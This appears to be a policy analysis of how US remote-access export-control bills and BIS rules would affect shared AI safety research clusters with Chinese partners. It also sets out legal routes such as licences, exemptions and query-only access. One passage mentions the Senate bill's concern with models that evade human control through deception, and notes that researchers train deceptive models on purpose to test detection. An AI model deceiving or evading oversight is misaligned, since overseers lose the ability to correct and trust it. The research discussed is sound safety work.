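The text the House passed covers every foreign person, although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The user does not have to be abroad. A Swiss researcher visiting Boston who logs in to a cluster in Zurich would fit the definition if the Secretary had found a serious risk. BIS would have little reason to regulate that researcher, but the bill leaves the choice to BIS.

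### The Senate version

Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments and organisations of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, their subsidiaries abroad, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
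| Services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | As in the House text, and also outside the United States |
| Test for risk | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only infrastructure as a service. It takes its definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which distinguishes three kinds of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, customers rent processors and storage and control the operating system. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and customers run their own code on them. With software as a service, customers only use the provider's program.

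A cluster that only answers queries would therefore seem to fall outside the Senate bill, since its users never control a machine. Ordinary accounts on a research cluster are harder to classify because users run their own code, but the operator usually controls the operating system and the queue, which looks more like a platform. A Chinese university that submits jobs to a shared queue might fall outside the bill, while one with full administrator rights over 20 servers would fall inside it.

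The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, wants to close that gap. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that a restricted company could train the same model on a managed platform, and recommends adding such platforms to the definition. The proposed wording would include managed services that let a customer train or "operate" a model. Some hosted models could then be covered by the law again, depending on how BIS read "operate".

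One passage of the Senate bill should worry safety researchers. It lists training a model that evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" as an example of serious risk. Researchers sometimes train deceptive models on purpose to find out whether tests can detect them. The bill exempts defensive cybersecurity, such as reporting vulnerabilities, but not this research. The Senate committee could still fix most of the problem by adding a sentence that excludes research aimed at detecting or preventing deception.

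The bill would also require Commerce to publish a report within a year on how to protect applicants' privacy, lower their costs and speed up licence decisions.

### Where the bill stands

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had the Senate version. Policy Soup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed the bill there in June 2026, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on either version since. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that a similar proposal by Representative Mike Lawler passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

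Members of Congress often attach stalled measures to the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which passes nearly every December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators planned to add three chip measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, which would directly affect a cluster in Zurich or Singapore.

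Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The chip measures still had opponents, including Tiahrt (2026), who urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave such additions out for the sake of the American chip industry.

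### The case for and against

The bill has support from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to none. Supporters mostly argue that the rules for renting should match the rules for buying. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Supporters also point to the amount of computing power involved. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026.

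The 757 H100s that Chinese users can share without a licence are about a tenth of one per cent of the estimated 670,000. Exempting safety clusters of that size would take away very little of what the supporters want, as long as companies could not use the exemption to open hundreds of them.

Part of the supporters' case has weakened since the vote. In January, Representative Gabe Amo could say that no clear or consistent safeguards protected American chips from remote access, but BIS has since adopted a safeguard by rule. However, BIS could withdraw the rule as quickly as it issued it, and a statute would be harder to reverse.

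Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* expects the bill to disrupt cloud companies' compliance systems. Caixin Global reports that the industry also fears privacy problems from closer identity checks and monitoring. IAPS supports the bill but warns that very broad wording could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services.

Calls for consistent rules on renting and buying chips also overlook that an operator can monitor a rented chip and cut the user off, which no one can do with a chip that has been sold and shipped abroad. This difference matters less once the user has downloaded a trained model, so the strongest argument against restricting remote access applies to work whose results stay on the cluster. A safety cluster could limit itself to such work far more easily than a commercial provider could.

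The Senate text would do much less damage to joint safety work than the other text. It does not restrict queries, covers fewer items and requires evidence that a use has caused a serious risk.

### Proposals to make cloud providers check and report

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify their customers' identities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* lists the dangers that concerned BIS, including foreign users who train large AI models. Cloud companies had already resisted the executive order behind the proposal, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

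If BIS revived the proposal, it would affect a Swiss foundation that rented machines from an American cloud company and passed the computing time on to researchers, because the foundation could count as a reseller. The proposal probably wouldn't cover a foundation that owned its machines, although data centres are already expected to investigate their customers under the November rule.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Companies that report now take a legal risk, because federal law generally stops them from giving customers' records to the government. Yet in the same press release Moolenaar says the bill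 will "require" companies to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes compulsory checks. The bill's official title, which concerns "exceptions for notifications" to the government, fits the voluntary version better.

Even voluntary reporting could cause problems for a safety cluster that runs on an American company's machines. The provider might mistake a red-teaming project for an attack and report it to the Commerce Department in good faith, and the Chinese partners might not find out. An operator that has to use such a provider should explain the experiments to it in advance.

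### Bills against joint research, and the example of NASA

Export controls regulate items and services, but some members of Congress want to ban the research itself. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would bar Americans from AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Under that wording, an American could break the law by writing an interpretability paper with a colleague at Tsinghua, even if they published everything and used no controlled chips. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

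The SAFE Research Act would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain foreign organisations or did so in the previous five years. The House put it in its defence bill in 2025, but the final law left it out after universities objected. Covering past collaborations is a particular deterrent, because a scientist who joins a lawful project today could lose a grant for it later.

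Congress has already restricted space research in a similar way. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in its annual spending laws since 2011, bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it. NASA can also go ahead if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology, and notifies Congress in advance.

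In 2013 organisers of a conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese nationals because of the amendment, and some astronomers boycotted the meeting. NASA later decided that the law did not require the exclusion and let the Chinese nationals apply again. In 2023 NASA used the certification procedure so that scientists it funds could ask China for Moon samples, and China has since agreed to lend some to American universities. An exception can therefore work, but it took more than a decade to produce this small loan.

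The amendment restricts only bilateral work, and NASA has continued to take part in multilateral projects that include China. If Congress passed a similar rule for AI, a cluster owned by a Swiss foundation or an international organisation, with members from many countries, would be in a better position than a joint laboratory of one American and one Chinese university. The organisers could write that structure into the charter now with little effort.

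### Whether researchers already stay away

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers about whether legal worries keep them from joint projects. The best evidence comes from other fields and suggests that many scientists are cautious even when their work is lawful.

In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About two-thirds worried about collaborating with China, and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research in the United States. The survey took place in 2021 and 2022, around the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that prosecuted several academics, mostly over undisclosed ties rather than export controls. The fear may have eased since then, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

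Institutions can also be more cautious than the law requires. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE, the engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies also held back in technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they could not tell whether speaking there counted as an export.

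Lawyers' caution will probably delay a safety cluster more than the rules themselves. An American university could reasonably refuse to let its staff work alongside a Chinese company until it has official confirmation that the work is legal. A written opinion or licence from BIS is therefore valuable even for work that needs no permission.

### A licence for a named programme

The operator could ask BIS to license a defined programme with listed institutions, projects and chips, and rules for trained weights. The supplier would normally apply for a licence covering new chips, and the operator for one covering chips already in the building.

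BIS has approved people by list before, as in June 2026, when it exempted named organisations from its order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. It can also combine a sale with supervision, as its conditions for chip sales to China show. However, nobody appears to have obtained such a licence for a research cluster.

The programme might need an amendment for each new partner, and American officials would know who was working on what. Some Chinese institutions would find that hard to accept, and Chinese law would limit what they could tell BIS directly. Still, this is the only route that allows Chinese users more than 12,000,000 TPP without new legislation or a new regulation.

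### An agreement between governments

An agreement could commit the United States to issue the necessary licences for years at a time. The United States and the host would have to sign it. China would not strictly have to, but Chinese laboratories might be reluctant to use a cluster that their government had not endorsed.

Official talks so far give limited grounds for hope. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments began new talks in 2026, and the July talks covered the dispute over distillation. In November BIS released its remote access rule days before Presidents Trump and Xi were to meet. Neither government appears to have announced an agreement on joint testing or shared computing power.

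In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 agreement on science and technology for five years, but American officials limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material. That programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing weapon designs. Technical staff from rival states can evidently cooperate on a shared danger, although one scandal can end the work.

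A smaller agreement between Washington and a host looks more achievable. Singapore is already asking for "trusted access" for its own firms, and it could ask for that arrangement to include a safety cluster. The cluster would lose some independence, because its chips could become leverage in the next trade dispute. Washington and Beijing have already used export controls this way, by trading suspensions of them.

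### An exemption for safety research

BIS could write an exemption on its own authority, as it did for commercial recommender systems. Congress could also put one in the Remote Access Security Act.

The exemption for work on technical standards is the closest precedent for one covering safety tests. BIS issued it in June 2020, a year after the Huawei listing drove American companies away from standards meetings, and widened it in 2022 and 2024. It applies even to listed organisations, so a matching exemption for safety tests would let a Boston team send an unpublished test script to a listed university in Beijing. The standards exemption does not cover chips, so BIS would need a second provision for computing power.

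BIS also has a licence exception for exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear safeguards. It would probably need amending before anyone could use it for advanced AI chips, but it shows that American export rules can make an exception for an international inspector. Such an exception would suit a cluster built to test ways of verifying AI agreements.

Safety research is hard to define. Companies would be tempted to describe ordinary development as safety work, and some techniques serve both purposes. BIS could avoid relying on the label by basing the exemption on conditions it can observe, such as a neutral operator, a cap on computing power, logs open to inspection, and a rule that retrained models stay on the machines.

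The most immediate way to seek changes to the November rule is to comment on it by 19 January 2027. BIS put the rule into force before taking comments. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Safety researchers could also ask whether the limit applies to each user or to all users together, and whether queries to a hosted model count. An answer may not come quickly, since BIS issued its October 2022 chip controls in the same way and took a year to revise them.

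### Publishing everything, or only answering queries

Two routes need no new permission below the limit on computing power. One is to publish all methods and results, which keeps most of the researchers' exchanges outside the EAR. President Reagan's directive on fundamental research has supported that freedom since 1985. Researchers who take this route would have to give up secret tests, dangerous findings and closed models. A Singapore foundation would still need its delivery licence.

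The other route is query-only access, which BIS's opinions on hosted software support, though it would mainly limit interpretability research. The main reason for doubt is the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which restricted sending the models out of the United States "in any manner" but, as IAPS points out, did not make clear whether that included remote use. Anthropic acted as though it did. If Congress adopted the House text, BIS could settle the question by requiring licences for queries.

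| Route | Who must act | Closest precedent | What joint work would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a named programme | Supplier or operator, then BIS | Approved organisations in the Anthropic order | Freedom to add partners quickly, and privacy from US officials |
| Agreement between governments | The United States and the host, preferably also China | The narrowed science agreement of 2024 | Independence from trade and diplomatic disputes |
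| Exemption for safety research | BIS or Congress | The technical standards exemption | Little, but the conditions could exclude some projects |
| Published-only work | The researchers | The fundamental research exclusion | Secret tests, hazardous findings and closed models |
| Query-only access | The laboratory and the operator | BIS's opinions on hosted software | Most interpretability work |

A new cluster would do best to start with published work on open models, with its Chinese users well below the limit. It could add queries to closed models once a laboratory was willing to offer one and had asked BIS about it. Meanwhile, the operator could apply for a licence for one larger project, preferably in verification, where shared machines matter most and the small scale of the other routes is most limiting. The exemption is worth requesting before 19 January, but buying chips on the assumption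 that BIS will grant it would be unwise.
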